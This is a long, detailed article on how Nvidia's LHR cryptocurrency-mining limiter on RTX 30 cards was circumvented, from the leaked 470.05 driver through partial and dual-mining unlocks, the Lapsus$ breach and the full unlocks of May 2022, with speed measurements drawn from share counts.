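On one reading, the limit was only in the driver. *NVIDIA RTX 3060 Hashrate Limiter Defeated*, a TechPowerUp report by btarunr, calls the limiter "purely driver based" and suggests that Nvidia forgot to add it to 470.05, which programmers were developing in parallel with the public drivers. Wuebbling had also announced it as a feature of the card's "software drivers". The Legit Reviews test fits this reading too, because changing the driver would not have doubled the speed if the chip or the vBIOS had enforced the limit independently.

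Smith thinks the card did check signatures, and that 470.05 passed because Nvidia had signed it. This explains the test equally well. The two readings differ only on what would have happened if a miner had edited a driver, and 470.05 can't show which is right because nobody had edited it.

The evidence that a real check existed is indirect and weak. In mid-March, PC Gamer had seen no proof that anyone had got past the limit by modifying a driver. At the end of April, Smith judged that the throttle had largely held up apart from Nvidia's own mistake. However, Windows itself normally refuses to load a driver with a broken signature, and after 15 March miners had little reason to try anything harder than downloading 470.05.

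A test from before the launch might be stronger evidence. When CryptoLeo mined Ethereum on the RTX 3060 in February, the hash rate fell from 41.5 MH/s to about 25 after roughly a minute. 3DCenter (2021) noted that Nvidia had not yet released a driver for the card and speculated that at least part of the limit was in the BIOS. The hardware site VideoCardz, as quoted by RawMangoJuli on a German forum, made the same inference. However, a card cannot mine without a driver. If CryptoLeo used one for the laptop RTX 3060, which has the same chip, then something on the card itself probably slowed the mining. If CryptoLeo had an early copy of the desktop driver, that driver could have caused the slowdown, so the test would not be evidence of a limit on the card.

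Nvidia admitted that the driver included code that removes the limiter, not that its programmers had left the limiter out. Perhaps the card slowed down by default, and Nvidia's engineers could switch this off from a driver they had signed. This is a guess, but it would explain both CryptoLeo's result and why 470.05 worked without a new vBIOS.

A driver can read both the slot width and the display connection, and Smith attributed these checks to the driver. The slot and display conditions are therefore poor evidence for PC Gamer's view that the limiter ran deep into the hardware.

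Smith's account is more likely, if only because Nvidia was already signing its firmware and had told several journalists about the check. But even a perfect check would have protected only the driver's code, and whether a card ran at half speed still depended on what Nvidia put in that code.

### The reissued RTX 3060 and the new minimum drivers

Nvidia could not recall 470.05, so it changed the cards it had yet to sell. On 29 April 2021 it released driver 466.27. ComputerBase's *GeForce 466.27 WHQL* (2021) quotes the release notes, which described the driver as "required for product shipped starting mid-May". RTX 3060 cards shipped from then on would not work with older drivers. Gigabyte's support page for its revised card, *GeForce RTX™ 3060 GAMING OC 12G (Rev. 2.0)*, lists no driver older than 466.27.

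Nvidia did not explain how the new cards would reject older drivers. In *NVIDIA Updates GeForce RTX 3060 Ethereum Throttle*, Smith (2021) made what he called an educated guess that Nvidia had probably blown one or more eFuses, tiny links inside a chip that the factory can burn out permanently. The chip would then reject any vBIOS below a certain version, the newer vBIOS would reject older drivers, and the newer drivers would apply the throttle. Games consoles use a similar chain to stop owners from going back to vulnerable software, and Nvidia had experience with this from making the Nintendo Switch's chip.

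A simpler mechanism was certainly also in place. Nvidia gave the revised card a new device number, and DV Hardware's *GeForce 466.27 WHQL needed for new RTX 3060 cards* explains that this made older drivers unusable with it. A Windows driver lists the device numbers it supports. The list in 470.05 dated from March and did not include the new card, so Windows would not install the driver for it.

The new device number also avoided a problem with Nvidia's version numbers. Driver 466.27 is newer than 470.05 despite its lower number, because Nvidia was developing the 470 series separately. A rule that accepted "466.27 or higher" would have allowed 470.05, the driver Nvidia wanted to block.

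A device number alone is a fairly weak barrier, however. The list is a text file that an owner can edit, although doing so breaks the package's signature, which Windows checks. If Smith was right about the fuses, an owner who bypassed that check would still have had to defeat the one on the card.

Nvidia used the same method when it extended the limit to other models in May. Driver 466.47 added support for revised versions of the RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti, all with new device numbers, according to ComputerBase's *GeForce 466.47 WHQL* (2021). The RTX 3070's number, for example, changed from 2484 to 2488. New numbers were even more necessary for these models than for the RTX 3060, because miners already had many unrestricted drivers for the older versions.

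### Why the first cards stayed exposed

The repair did not affect RTX 3060 cards already in people's computers. Their chips and vBIOS accepted driver 470.05, and Smith pointed out that the driver had no expiry date, so it would work indefinitely. In March, a Tom's Hardware reader posting as InvalidError also concluded that Nvidia could break compatibility with the old driver only by launching new hardware.

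Owners were still using the beta driver, 470.05, months later. In November 2021, *GIGABYTE VISION 3060 12GB*, a settings report by BananarSpliters on Kryptex's website, recorded 48.8 to 49.1 MH/s over 24 hours on a first-version card with that driver.

To keep an RTX 3060 unlocked, its owner had to keep the whole computer on one old beta driver. In the forum thread *Does the NBMiner ethereum -LHR bypass only work with newer versions*, one owner described buying an RTX 3060 in March 2021 and mining at 50 MH/s with it. The owner had avoided newer versions of the card maker's tuning program because the release notes suggested that they would update the card's vBIOS. The owner then added an RTX 3060 Ti with the limiter, which Windows would not recognise without a 471-series driver. The two cards had to share that driver, and the old RTX 3060 dropped to 26 MH/s.

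## Partial bypasses by mining below the threshold or mining two coins

Driver 470.05 did not work on the cards that Nvidia shipped from mid-May 2021, and it did not run on Linux at all. For miners who couldn't use it, the programmers of mining software found a way to leave the limiter running and mine just slowly enough to avoid triggering it. A card that stays at 70% of full speed earns more than one that starts at 100%, triggers the limiter and drops to 55%.

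An early partial bypass for the first RTX 3060 came in version 1.29 of the mining program lolMiner, released only for Linux. It ran the card at about three quarters of full speed, 40–45% faster than a locked card. It needed one of a narrow range of Linux drivers, but it worked through riser cables and with several cards in one computer, which made it more practical for mining farms than Nvidia's beta driver.

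On 15 August 2021, the developers of another program, NBMiner, released version 39.0, which did the same for the LHR v2 cards. These cards had been on sale for less than three months. btarunr's *NBMiner Update Restores up to 70% Mining Performance of NVIDIA LHR GPUs* called it the first public program to speed up mining on LHR cards, although private mining groups had already claimed to have their own. A reader replied that lolMiner had been first on the RTX 3060.

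### Choosing a target speed

NBMiner 39.0 lets users set a target speed as a percentage of the speed of an unrestricted card of the same model. The default is 68, which the developers found stable on most computers. A higher target makes the card faster but more likely to lock, and a locked card is much slower than one running at 68%.

An editor at HKEPC, a Hong Kong hardware site, tested an RTX 3080 Ti, according to the Chinese-language site UNIKO's Hardware. The card mined at 55.07 MH/s with the previous version of NBMiner and 72.23 MH/s with version 39.0 and a target of 69, a gain of 31%. Raising the target to 70 triggered the limiter.

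Cards of very different speeds could mine at roughly the same percentage of their unrestricted hash rate. Liu (2021), in *NBMiner Partially Cracks Nvidia Anti-Mining Limiter*, expected up to 41 MH/s from an RTX 3060 Ti that would reach about 60 MH/s without a limit. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 30 LHR Series Graphics Cards Tested In Ethereum Mining* reports up to 70% on the RTX 3060 Ti, 3070 Ti and 3080 Ti. The threshold therefore appears to scale with each model's unrestricted speed, since a fixed limit in MH/s would have held the RTX 3080 Ti to a much smaller share of its speed than the RTX 3060 Ti.

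2Miners tested four mining programs on the RTX 3080 Ti, which reaches 116 MH/s without the hash rate limit. The NBMiner results come from 2Miners' *How to Fully Unlock Nvidia LHR Graphics Cards with NBMiner* (2022), and the others come from its earlier articles on GMiner, lolMiner and T-Rex.

| Program | Released | Hash rate per card | Share of full speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No workaround, locked | – | 64 MH/s | 55% |
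| NBMiner 39.0 | 15 August 2021 | 77–78 MH/s | 67% |
| GMiner 2.68 | 15 September 2021 | 77–78 MH/s | 67% |
| lolMiner 1.33 | 1 October 2021 | 81 MH/s | 70% |
| T-Rex 0.24.0 | 7 October 2021 | 79–85 MH/s | Up to 73% |
| lolMiner 1.36 | 15 November 2021 | 82 MH/s | 71% |
| NBMiner 40.1 | 24 November 2021 | 83–85 MH/s | 72% |

These numbers show that every program beat the lock, but they aren't good enough to rank the programs. Most are the rates the programs themselves displayed. For some versions, 2Miners also counted shares, which are near-miss solutions that a mining program sends to the pool as proof of work. Shares arrive at random, so a count of n shares has an error of about 1/√n. The T-Rex check produced 85.9 MH/s per card from only 149 shares, an error of about 8%, so the true rate could easily have been 79 or 93. The lolMiner 1.33 result is more precise, with an error of about 2%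 from 2,051 shares. lolMiner also had a small advantage because 2Miners ran at least one of its two cards with slightly faster memory.

The gain from NBMiner 39.0 to 40.1 is probably real, since the developers raised the default target from 68 to 74 in version 39.6. For that version, they listed 45.5 MH/s as typical for an RTX 3060 Ti with overclocked memory. 2Miners credits version 40.1 with the improvement, but most of it seems to have come earlier, as the 40.1 release notes list only a fix for false lock detection and support for future cards (NBMiner, 2021).

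Programmers probably raised the threshold by learning to arrange the same work so that the detector reacted to it less. HKEPC's card locked at 70 in August, but a few versions later NBMiner's developers considered 74 a safe default. T-Rex's recommended starting target also rose, from 71 in T-Rex 0.24.0 to 78 in the last edition of its instructions. Rewriting the program could not have moved the threshold if the limiter simply counted guesses per second. Nvidia might have made the limiter more lenient in the meantime, but this is unlikely, because a user in the NBMiner 40.1 discussion had found that the newest drivers lowered the hash rate.

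How they did this is mostly unknown. T-Rex's developers scrambled their program's machine code to hinder reverse engineering, which kept the method from rival programmers and presumably from Nvidia. In the low-power mode of NBMiner 39.3, a card's power consumption rises and falls in a regular cycle, and 2Miners saw large swings in power and memory load with GMiner. These programs may have alternated between bursts of mining and short pauses. The memory load was steady with NBMiner 39.0, so that version probably spread the slowdown more evenly.

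### The control loop in T-Rex

No single target suited every card. 2Miners ran lolMiner 1.34 on two cards of the same model with the memory clock raised by 1,200 MHz, and one locked constantly while the other kept mining. After 2Miners lowered the unstable card's memory clock to +1,000 MHz, it locked only three times in 61.5 hours.

Finding the best setting by hand for each card would have taken days on a large farm, so the programmers automated it. T-Rex's documentation describes a loop:

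1. The owner chooses a target between 10% and 95% of full speed, or leaves the choice to the program.
2. The program mines at that target and watches for a sudden fall in the hash rate, which it treats as an LHR lock.
3. After a lock, it stops mining on that card for about 20 seconds so that the limiter resets.
4. It starts again, with a lower target if locks have been frequent.
5. If the card then runs for a while without a lock, the program tries a slightly higher target.

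The program could not directly read the limiter's state, so it inferred the state from the card's speed. Until T-Rex 0.24.4, a brief slowdown, such as from switching on a monitor connected to the card, could look like a lock and cause a needless pause.

T-Rex 0.25.15, released in 2022, let owners set separate timings for raising and lowering the target. With the example values, which later became the defaults, the program raises the target every five minutes and lowers it when locks come more often than every two hours. The release also cut the size of each change from 0.5 to 0.1 percentage points.

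When the developers added automatic tuning to T-Rex, the program tried higher targets by default. In the forum thread *A way to stop trex miner from increasing tune?*, an owner of six RTX 3060 Ti cards had already found that 74.5 was the best target. But T-Rex kept raising the target by half a point, tripping the limiter and lowering it again, and it sometimes crashed. Another user explained how to turn the tuning off. In the last edition of T-Rex's instructions, automatic tuning only lowers the target by default.

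NBMiner's developers built a similar loop in stages. NBMiner 39.2 could detect a lock and recover from it. Version 39.3 also lowered the target by 0.1 after each lock, up to ten times. Version 39.6 lowered it by 0.5, up to six times, but kept the target unchanged if more than 15 minutes had passed since the previous lock.

Detecting the lock reliably was harder than clearing it. According to NBMiner's *Releases*, versions 39.7 and 40.0 both fixed bugs that made the program miss locks. Version 40.1 then fixed a bug that, with the newest Nvidia drivers, made 40.0 report locks that had not happened.

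Version 39.7 also enabled the partial unlock by default for the first RTX 3060, except under Windows driver 470.05, where the card had no limit. Owners who needed a newer driver for a second card could recover part of the lost speed.

### When a higher target pays

A card with a high target mines faster but spends more time paused. Suppose it runs at a fraction f of its full rate H for T seconds, then locks and pauses for 20 seconds. Its average hash rate is:

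f × H × T ÷ (T + 20)

Take an RTX 3080 Ti with H = 116 MH/s. At a 70% target with no locks, it averages 81.2 MH/s. At a 75% target it makes 87 MH/s while it is running, so the two settings are equal when:

87 × T ÷ (T + 20) = 81.2, which gives T = 280 seconds

The 75% target is better only if the card mines for more than 280 seconds between locks.

| Mining time between locks | Average at a 75% target |
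|---|---|
| 1 minute | 65.3 MH/s |
| 280 seconds | 81.2 MH/s |
| 15 minutes | 85.1 MH/s |
| 2 hours | 86.8 MH/s |

If the card locks every minute, the workaround is hardly better than leaving it locked at 64 MH/s. The calculation also slightly overstates the benefit of the higher target, because it ignores the time the card spends at the locked speed before the program detects the lock.

When 2Miners ran GMiner with its main tuning setting at the maximum of 10, the cards locked repeatedly from the moment the program started. With the setting at 4, they locked so rarely that the pauses took up only about 0.3% of the time. With lolMiner 1.32a, each card locked seven times in the first 25 minutes, or about once every three and a half minutes, which is more often than the break-even point in the example. The hash rate then settled, and after an hour it was 76–78 MH/s.

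A smaller increase in the target raises output only if locks are rarer. The break-even mining time between locks is 20 seconds multiplied by the lower target and divided by the difference between the two targets. Going from 75% to 75.1% therefore raises output only if the card mines for more than 15,000 seconds between locks, a little over four hours. T-Rex's two-hour rule allowed more frequent locks than that, but a 20-second pause every two hours reduces the card's output by less than 0.3%.

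### Mining two coins at once

A partial unlock left more than a quarter of the card's mining capacity unused. Some owners avoided this by mining other coins instead of Ethereum. A reader of btarunr's article wrote that the members of one mining pool who had LHR cards mined Ravencoin or Ergo. T-Rex 0.24.0, released on 7 October 2021, let owners mine two coins at once, with about 30% of the card's capacity on Ethereum and about 70% on another coin.

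The card still could not mine Ethereum alone at full speed, although a forum user called legcramp announced this method as "Fully Unlocked". HotHardware's *Crypto Miners Found A Clever Workaround To NVIDIA's GeForce Hashrate Limiter* explained more carefully that miners could reach full performance only by splitting the work between two coins.

Mining two coins mainly required enough memory, because each of these coins has its own large table and the card has to hold both to switch between them quickly.

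| Pair | Memory needed | RTX 30 cards with a limiter and enough memory in October 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Ethereum and Ergo | 8 GB | All |
| Ethereum and Ravencoin | 8 GB on Linux, 10 GB on Windows | All on Linux; RTX 3060, 3080 and 3080 Ti on Windows |
| Ethereum and Conflux | 10 GB | RTX 3060, 3080 and 3080 Ti |

The RTX 3060, the cheapest card of the group, has 12 GB of memory and could mine every pair of coins. The more expensive RTX 3060 Ti, 3070 and 3070 Ti have only 8 GB, so they could not mine Conflux alongside Ethereum, and they needed Linux to mine Ravencoin alongside it.

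2Miners tested two of the pairs on its RTX 3080 Ti cards, after mining Ergo and Ravencoin each alone for comparison. The last column is the sum of the two coins' speeds, each as a share of that coin's full speed, using the middle of each range.

| Pair | Ethereum | Second coin | Second coin alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum and Ergo | 26–30 MH/s | 196–202 MH/s | 259 MH/s | 101% |
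| Ethereum and Ravencoin | 34–35 MH/s | 35–37 MH/s | 54–56 MH/s | 95% |

The pairs used nearly all of the card's capacity, but 2Miners considered only the Ravencoin pair stable enough to use. With Ergo, T-Rex started at 30% on Ethereum and had to lower it to 22 or 23% over two hours. A user in the HiveOS forum thread *Trex 0.24.0 lhr dual mining unlock* got about 31 MH/s on Ethereum and 150 MH/s on Ergo from an RTX 3080, but also saw the hash rate fluctuate.

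Ergo was the harder coin to pair with Ethereum because the limiter reacted to it too. The T-Rex tips that legcramp copied into the forum advise owners to find settings at which Ergo alone does not cause a lock, and only then add Ethereum. But the limiter restricted Ergo less than Ethereum. NBMiner's release notes on NewReleases suggest a starting target of 85% for Ergo on cards like the RTX 3060 Ti and 3070, and 100% on cards with the faster GDDR6X memory, such as the RTX 3080 Ti.

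A card mining only Ethereum could stay at around 70% without a lock, but when mining two coins, T-Rex's default was 30% Ethereum, and with Ravencoin the program still went down to 29% in 2Miners' test. The detector must therefore have reacted to more than the number of Ethash reads. Perhaps it also measured how busy the memory was overall, and a second coin that filled the idle time made the Ethereum work more likely to trigger the lock. Nvidia has never confirmed this.

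### When two coins pay better than one

Whether to mine two coins depended on their relative value. Let E be what a card would earn on Ethereum at full speed and X what it would earn on the other coin at full speed. Dual mining earns 0.3E + 0.7X, while a 70% partial unlock earns 0.7E. Dual mining is better when:

0.3E + 0.7X > 0.7E, or X > 0.57E

If X is greater than E, the owner should mine only the other coin. Dual mining is therefore the best choice only when the second coin earns between 57% and 100% as much as Ethereum would on an unrestricted card.

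The range is narrower with 2Miners' measurements. Its card ran Ethereum at 30% and Ravencoin at 65% when mining both, while T-Rex's partial unlock ran Ethereum at 73%. At these rates, dual mining earns more than the partial unlock only if X exceeds 0.66E, and Ravencoin alone earns more than dual mining if X exceeds about 0.86E.

Fees and electricity further reduce the gain from dual mining. T-Rex's developers took a fee of 1%, or 2% for Ergo, Conflux and any pair that included either. Ravencoin's algorithm also uses more electricity than Ethereum's because it does more arithmetic. 2Miners concluded that dual mining with Ravencoin could be more profitable than the partial unlock "under certain conditions", which seems right.

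### Why the threshold could not stay secret

The slowdown itself revealed when a target was too high, so any owner could search for the threshold.

There are 500 possible targets between 50% and 100% in steps of 0.1 percentage points. A program that repeatedly tries the middle of the range and discards half needs only nine tests to search them. Each target needed hours of testing before anyone could trust it, because a card near the threshold could run for a day before it locked, but the card still earned money during the test.

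Programmers could also use the lock to test changes to the mining program. If a new version ran at 74% where the old one had locked at 70%, they knew it was better, even without knowing exactly what the detector measured. The developers then made the change a default, so every user got it with the next download. Automatic tuning only had to handle differences between individual cards.

Nvidia could have made miners lose more time searching for a safe target by lengthening the locks. In the earlier example, the break-even time between locks is 14 times the length of a lock, so if a lock lasted an hour instead of 20 seconds, the 75% target would be worthwhile only if locks came more than 14 hours apart. Nvidia could also have cut the speed further. A TechPowerUp moderator posting as Solaris17 wondered why it had not limited mining to 10%, and guessed that the limiter relied on rules of thumb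 that might also affect other work. That is a plausible reason for restraint, and miners would still have found a safe target eventually under a harsher or longer penalty.

The partial unlocks seem to have worked less well against LHR v3, the revised limiter of 2022. In *Turn off LHR unlock on RTX 3080 12 GB*, Chris wrote that he had tried all the popular mining programs on that card and found that most of their unlock features worked poorly. He asked other HiveOS users how to turn unlocking off.

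## Stolen source code and the full unlock of May 2022

At the start of 2022, mining programs could run most cards with the limiter at about three quarters of full speed without triggering it. In late February, two offers of a full unlock appeared within about a week of each other. One was malware, and the other came from hackers who had broken into Nvidia.

### A fake unlocker

A GitHub user called Sergey advertised a program named "Nvidia RTX LHR v2 Unlocker" and promised to release it at the end of the month. According to Tom's Hardware's *Utility Supposedly Restores Full Mining Performance on Nvidia GPUs*, the program would alter the vBIOS of RTX 30 cards and of Nvidia's RTX A-series workstation cards. Users would also need a driver that Sergey had modified, which the program would install automatically on Windows. TechSpot's *This GPU hash rate unlocker was just malware* (2022) adds that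 users would have to get this driver from private servers.

Sergey gave a hash rate for almost every card, such as up to 115 MH/s for the RTX 3080 Ti. That is close to the card's unrestricted speed, but anyone could have calculated it from the memory bandwidth. The method was much harder to believe, because no public tool could yet break the signature lock on Nvidia's vBIOS. A Tom's Hardware reader posting as digitalgriffin pointed out that if the program worked, somebody must have compromised Nvidia's security keys.

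Sergey released the program a few days early, according to Digital Trends' *That disruptive crypto mining tool has a dark secret*. On 23 February, Tom's Hardware removed its links to the download and warned that the installer appeared to infect PowerShell, a command program built into Windows. Stuff's *Ethereum miners expected a GPU gold mine, might've received malware instead* (2022) notes that Tom's Hardware and PC Gamer had first reported on the tool favourably. But Tom's Hardware had advised readers to wait a few weeks before trying it.

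### What Lapsus$ took from Nvidia

Also on 23 February, Nvidia discovered a break-in on its network. A hacking group called Lapsus$ soon claimed responsibility. Most of its members were thought to be teenagers, and a court later found that an 18-year-old from Oxford was a member (Lanterman, 2023).

Nvidia confirmed the theft on 1 March. In a statement printed in IT Pro's *Nvidia confirms data breach as hackers make additional demands* (2022), Nvidia said the intruder had taken employee credentials and "some Nvidia proprietary information" and had begun leaking it. The statement does not mention the limiter. Cybersecurity Dive (2022) reported that Nvidia did not name the intruder.

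Lapsus$ claimed far more, saying it had 1 TB of data, including source code and other files on LHR, and it put part of this online. The published files included source code for Nvidia's gaming and data centre drivers, internal documentation, and configuration files for unreleased chips, according to *Nvidia Hacked*, a SemiAnalysis article by a chip industry analyst. SecurityWeek reported that Have I Been Pwned, a service that tracks data breaches, counted leaked credentials for about 71,300 employees.

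| Subject | What Lapsus$ claimed | What Nvidia or outsiders confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of data | 1 TB, including a 250 GB folder on hardware | Nvidia gave no figure |
| Employee accounts | It had leaked scrambled passwords | Nvidia confirmed that credentials were stolen |
| Driver source code | It had stolen the code and released some of it | SemiAnalysis described it; Nvidia confirmed only "proprietary information" |
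| The limiter | It had source code and other files on LHR | Nvidia's statement does not mention them |
| A full bypass | It had one for sale | No public demonstration |
| Counter-attack | Nvidia had hacked the group and encrypted its copy of the data, but it had a backup | Nvidia said only that it had no evidence of ransomware on its own systems |

The hackers also appear to have stolen two expired certificates that Nvidia had used to sign software. Bill Demirkapi, a researcher quoted by SecurityWeek, found that Windows still accepted drivers signed with them. *NVIDIA suffers cybersecurity incident* (2022), a notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute (INCIBE), links the certificates to malware.

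The certificates might have helped someone get Windows to load an altered driver, but they probably wouldn't have helped the driver pass the handshake with the card and its vBIOS. The handshake presumably used different keys, and there is no public sign that Lapsus$ had them.

### The demands and the million-dollar bypass

Lapsus$ first wanted money, then demanded a firmware update to remove the limit from all RTX 30 cards. In return, the group would "forget about" the hardware folder, according to its announcement, quoted in HotHardware's *Hackers Threaten NVIDIA With 1TB Data Leak*. The group said that LHR harmed gaming as well as mining. HotHardware had not seen this claim anywhere else, and Expreview's 2021 tests contradict it.

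On 1 March, the group added a demand that Nvidia make its drivers for Windows, macOS and Linux open source "from now on and forever". If Nvidia refused, Lapsus$ would publish the design files for all its recent graphics chips that Friday. Brett Callow, an analyst at the security company Emsisoft, could not think of another attack with such odd non-cash demands. He told The Daily Swig that the hackers were probably gamers or miners themselves (*Nvidia hackers allegedly attempting to blackmail company into open-sourcing GPU drivers*, 2022).

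According to SemiAnalysis, Nvidia had not agreed to any of this by 3 March. It evidently never removed the limit, since mining programmers were still working to defeat it in May.

Meanwhile, the group offered to sell a bypass. AleksandarK reports in *Hackers Threaten to Release NVIDIA GPU Drivers Code* that it was for LHR v2 on the GA102 to GA104 chips, which Nvidia used in the RTX 3060 Ti and faster cards. The group asked $1 million for it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Hacker Seeks $1 Million for LHR Ethereum Bypass* (2022). SemiAnalysis adds, without giving proof, that the group had compiled a driver without the limiter and first sold it for $10.

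The group's main selling point was that buyers would not have to replace the card's firmware. In a message that Digital Trends quotes, it advertised this as "big money for any miner developer". Such a bypass would avoid the signed vBIOS, and a developer could build it into an ordinary mining program.

Tom's Hardware doubted that even a large mining operation would pay the price, and a rough calculation supports this. A full-speed RTX 3080 Ti earned around $3.50 a day in February 2022. Partial unlocks already recovered about 73% of its speed, so a full unlock was worth another 95 cents a day. Ethereum mining ended about 200 days after the offer. If earnings had stayed the same, a miner would have needed around 5,300 of these cards to recover $1 million:

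1,000,000 ÷ (0.95 × 200) ≈ 5,300

A developer charging a 1% fee would have made 3.5 cents per card per day and would have needed more than 140,000 additional cards.

Lapsus$ also said that it would not publish a bypass for free because it did not want to "brick" cards (make them permanently unusable). But IT Pro quoted the group as saying that "any developer with a good brain" could compile one from the files already online. Police later arrested several suspected members. PC Gamer's *Nvidia's GPU mining limiter has been fully unlocked* concluded in May that the group had probably never had the chance to release its own bypass.

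### Two full unlocks in two days

On 7 May 2022, the mining software company NiceHash announced that its program QuickMiner could fully unlock LHR cards. The Block's *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround* (2022) reports that one of the company's services went down briefly the next day, possibly because so many people were trying to use it.

According to Club386's *Miners rejoice, gamers despair as NiceHash announces 100% LHR unlock*, the first version was a release candidate (an unfinished version for public testing) that ran only on Windows and unlocked only Ethash. It worked on every limited card except the two with LHR v3, the RTX 3050 and the RTX 3080 12GB. Users also had to mine through NiceHash.

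NBMiner 41.0 removed two of these restrictions on 8 May. It ran on Linux as well as Windows and worked with any Ethereum pool (Crypto Mining Blog, *NBMiner v41.0 With Full Nvidia LHR Unlock for Windows and Linux*, 2022). It did not fully unlock LHR v3 cards either.

A third program, lolMiner, followed with a full unlock in a test version. NewReleases' *lolMiner 1.50 public beta* lists support for LHR v1 and v2 cards and for every algorithm that the limiter slowed. Owners no longer had to split a card between two coins to get around the limiter, although they could still do so if it paid better.

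Until then, only Nvidia's beta driver of March 2021 had let a limited card mine only Ethereum at full speed. The new programs suited mining farms much better. 2Miners ran NBMiner 41.0 on cards connected through x1 risers, a setup that had not worked with the beta driver.

### What the release notes reveal

NiceHash did not explain its method, and Club386 suggests this was to keep Nvidia from easily blocking it. NBMiner's developers did not publish theirs either. Wilson notes in *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 30 LHR Graphics Cards Crypto Mining Unlocked In Linux* that both programs are closed source, which makes it hard for outsiders to see what changed. The release notes give only the conditions under which the unlock works.

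| Condition | NBMiner 41.0 | lolMiner 1.50 beta |
|---|---|---|
| Rights | Administrator | Administrator or root |
| Windows driver | 512.15 | 512.15 |
| Linux driver | 510.60 | 510.60.02 or 510.68 |
| On other drivers | Possible compatibility problems | Partial unlock at 79% |
| Card settings | Memory clock 100–200 MHz lower than before | Finish overclocking before the unlock, about 30 seconds after the start |

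NewReleases' *NBMiner v41.0* states that the program needs administrator rights (called root rights on Linux) for the 100% unlock. These rights let a program change parts of the computer that ordinary programs cannot, so the new method must have done more than adjust the pace of the mining calculations, which is how the partial unlocks worked.

The method required particular drivers, so it depended on details of Nvidia's software. A later version of NBMiner extended the unlock to older drivers, but it did not work with newer ones (512.95 and later on Windows). The notes include no instruction to replace the card's firmware.

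lolMiner's notes also suggest that the program disabled the limiter instead of hiding from it. They describe unlocked cards as behaving like cards with no limit when mining two coins, and they apply the unlock to all affected algorithms at once. NBMiner's developers removed their old partial modes from version 41.0, presumably because they expected the new unlock to replace them.

To a cautious owner, these conditions looked a bit like those of February's fake unlocker, which was also a closed program that needed deep access to the computer. The main difference was that NiceHash and NBMiner were well known and already had many users. Journalists were also more careful this time. Tom's Hardware tested QuickMiner before recommending anything, and one of its readers remarked on the improvement.

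### Checking the speed by counting shares

2Miners ran the most detailed test of NBMiner 41.0, using three Windows 10 computers, each with two RTX 3080 Ti cards and driver 512.15. The program ran for about a day on each computer, with slightly different power and memory settings. It displayed speeds of 115 to 118 MH/s per card, in line with the 116 MH/s expected without the limit.

The speed a program displays is weak evidence because the program calculates the number itself. A bug could inflate it, and a developer competing for users has a reason to show a high one. 2Miners therefore also counted the shares that each card sent to its mining pool, which pays miners for them. The pool can check each share with a single calculation, so a program cannot fake them. The count also reflects any time that a card loses to crashes, pauses or locks.

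The pool's difficulty setting was 8,726 million, which means that a card needs that many guesses on average to find one share. The first card found 1,122 shares in 22.35 hours, or 80,460 seconds. Its estimated hash rate is:

1,122 × 8,726,000,000 ÷ 80,460 ≈ 121.7 million hashes per second

| Computer | Running time | Displayed speed per card | Shares from each card | Speed calculated from shares |
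|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 h 21 min | 115–116 MH/s | 1,122 and 1,052 | 121.7 and 114.1 MH/s |
| 2 | 26 h 50 min | 117–118 MH/s | 1,308 and 1,304 | 118.2 and 117.8 MH/s |
| 3 | 27 h 46 min | 115–118 MH/s | 1,283 and 1,291 | 112.0 and 112.7 MH/s |

The results in the last column vary more than the displayed speeds because each card's result is based on only 1,000 to 1,300 shares, which gives a random error of about 3%, or 3 to 4 MH/s. The first card probably appeared faster than an unrestricted one only by chance.

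Combining the six cards' results gives a much better estimate. Together they found 7,360 shares, which works out to 115.9 MH/s per card with an error of about 1.2%, almost exactly the expected full speed. That total is too high to be luck, since six locked cards would have found only about 4,100 shares in the same time, and six partially unlocked cards running at 85 MH/s about 5,400.

2Miners also searched the program's log and found no message about an LHR lock. The lack of a message is weaker evidence than the share counts, since the developers had removed the old partial modes and may have removed their lock detection too. But a card locked for hours would have sent far fewer shares.

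A shorter test on the Linux-based HiveOS ran three cards for about five hours. The program displayed 117 to 119 MH/s per card, and estimates based on shares ranged from 110.7 to 121.2 MH/s. With about 250 shares per card, the error in these estimates is more than 6%, so the test shows that the unlock worked on Linux but gives only a rough measure of the speed.

2Miners recommended collecting more than 5,000 shares per card, which would take over four days at full speed and reduce the error to about 1.4%, but none of its own runs came close to that number. The Windows test also used six cards of the same model in a room at 15 °C, so it does not show how stable the unlock was on other cards or in a hot mining farm.

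### Other tests, and cards that failed

Two publications tested QuickMiner on the RTX 3080 Ti and got similar results. In *Nvidia's LHR Limiter Has Fallen, But Gamers Shouldn't Worry*, Tom's Hardware measured a steady 108 to 110 MH/s, up from 77. Benchmark.pl, a Polish hardware site, got 117 MH/s, compared with 85 to 88 before, according to PC Gamer.

The gap between the two results probably comes from the memory settings. Tom's Hardware used QuickMiner's "Medium" setting because its card, a model with Nvidia's own cooler, ran hot. Even at that setting, the memory reached 108 °C. NiceHash assumed much more aggressive overclocking when it estimated 120 MH/s for this model.

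| Program | Tester | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuickMiner | Tom's Hardware | 77 MH/s | 108–110 MH/s | About 42% |
| QuickMiner | Benchmark.pl | 85–88 MH/s | 117 MH/s | About 35% |
| NBMiner 41.0 | 2Miners | 83–85 MH/s | 116 MH/s | About 38% |

The "before" speeds are from partial unlocks, so the gains are for owners who already used a good mining program. A fully unlocked card was about 80% faster than a locked card at 64 MH/s.

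Ordinary users had more trouble than the testers. PC Gamer reports that a couple of people with a Zotac RTX 3060 said QuickMiner did not make their cards any faster. In the GitHub discussion of NBMiner 41.0, one owner of eight RTX 3060 Ti cards wrote that they ran well for several hours before some fell to 20 MH/s, a third of the model's usual 60 MH/s. An owner of three RTX 3080 Ti cards also described random drops to a third of full speed. Another user found that, after an error, a card stayed at a third of its speed until the computer restarted.

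Some of these failures were worse than an ordinary LHR lock, and nobody explained why. Forum reports overstate how common these problems were, because people with a working card have less reason to post. But they show that the unlock was less reliable on some computers than in 2Miners' test.

NBMiner's developers released version 41.3 within about two days and listed better stability first among its changes. In the GitHub discussion of *NBMiner v41.3* (2022), one user reported 13 hours without errors, and another said an RTX 3060 with LHR v2 rose from 36 to 46 MH/s. Some owners of the RTX 3060 Ti and 3070 Ti still had crashes.

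### 90% on LHR v3 cards

The first unlocks did not work on the two cards with LHR v3. When Tom's Hardware ran QuickMiner on an RTX 3080 12GB, the card stayed at around 65 MH/s.

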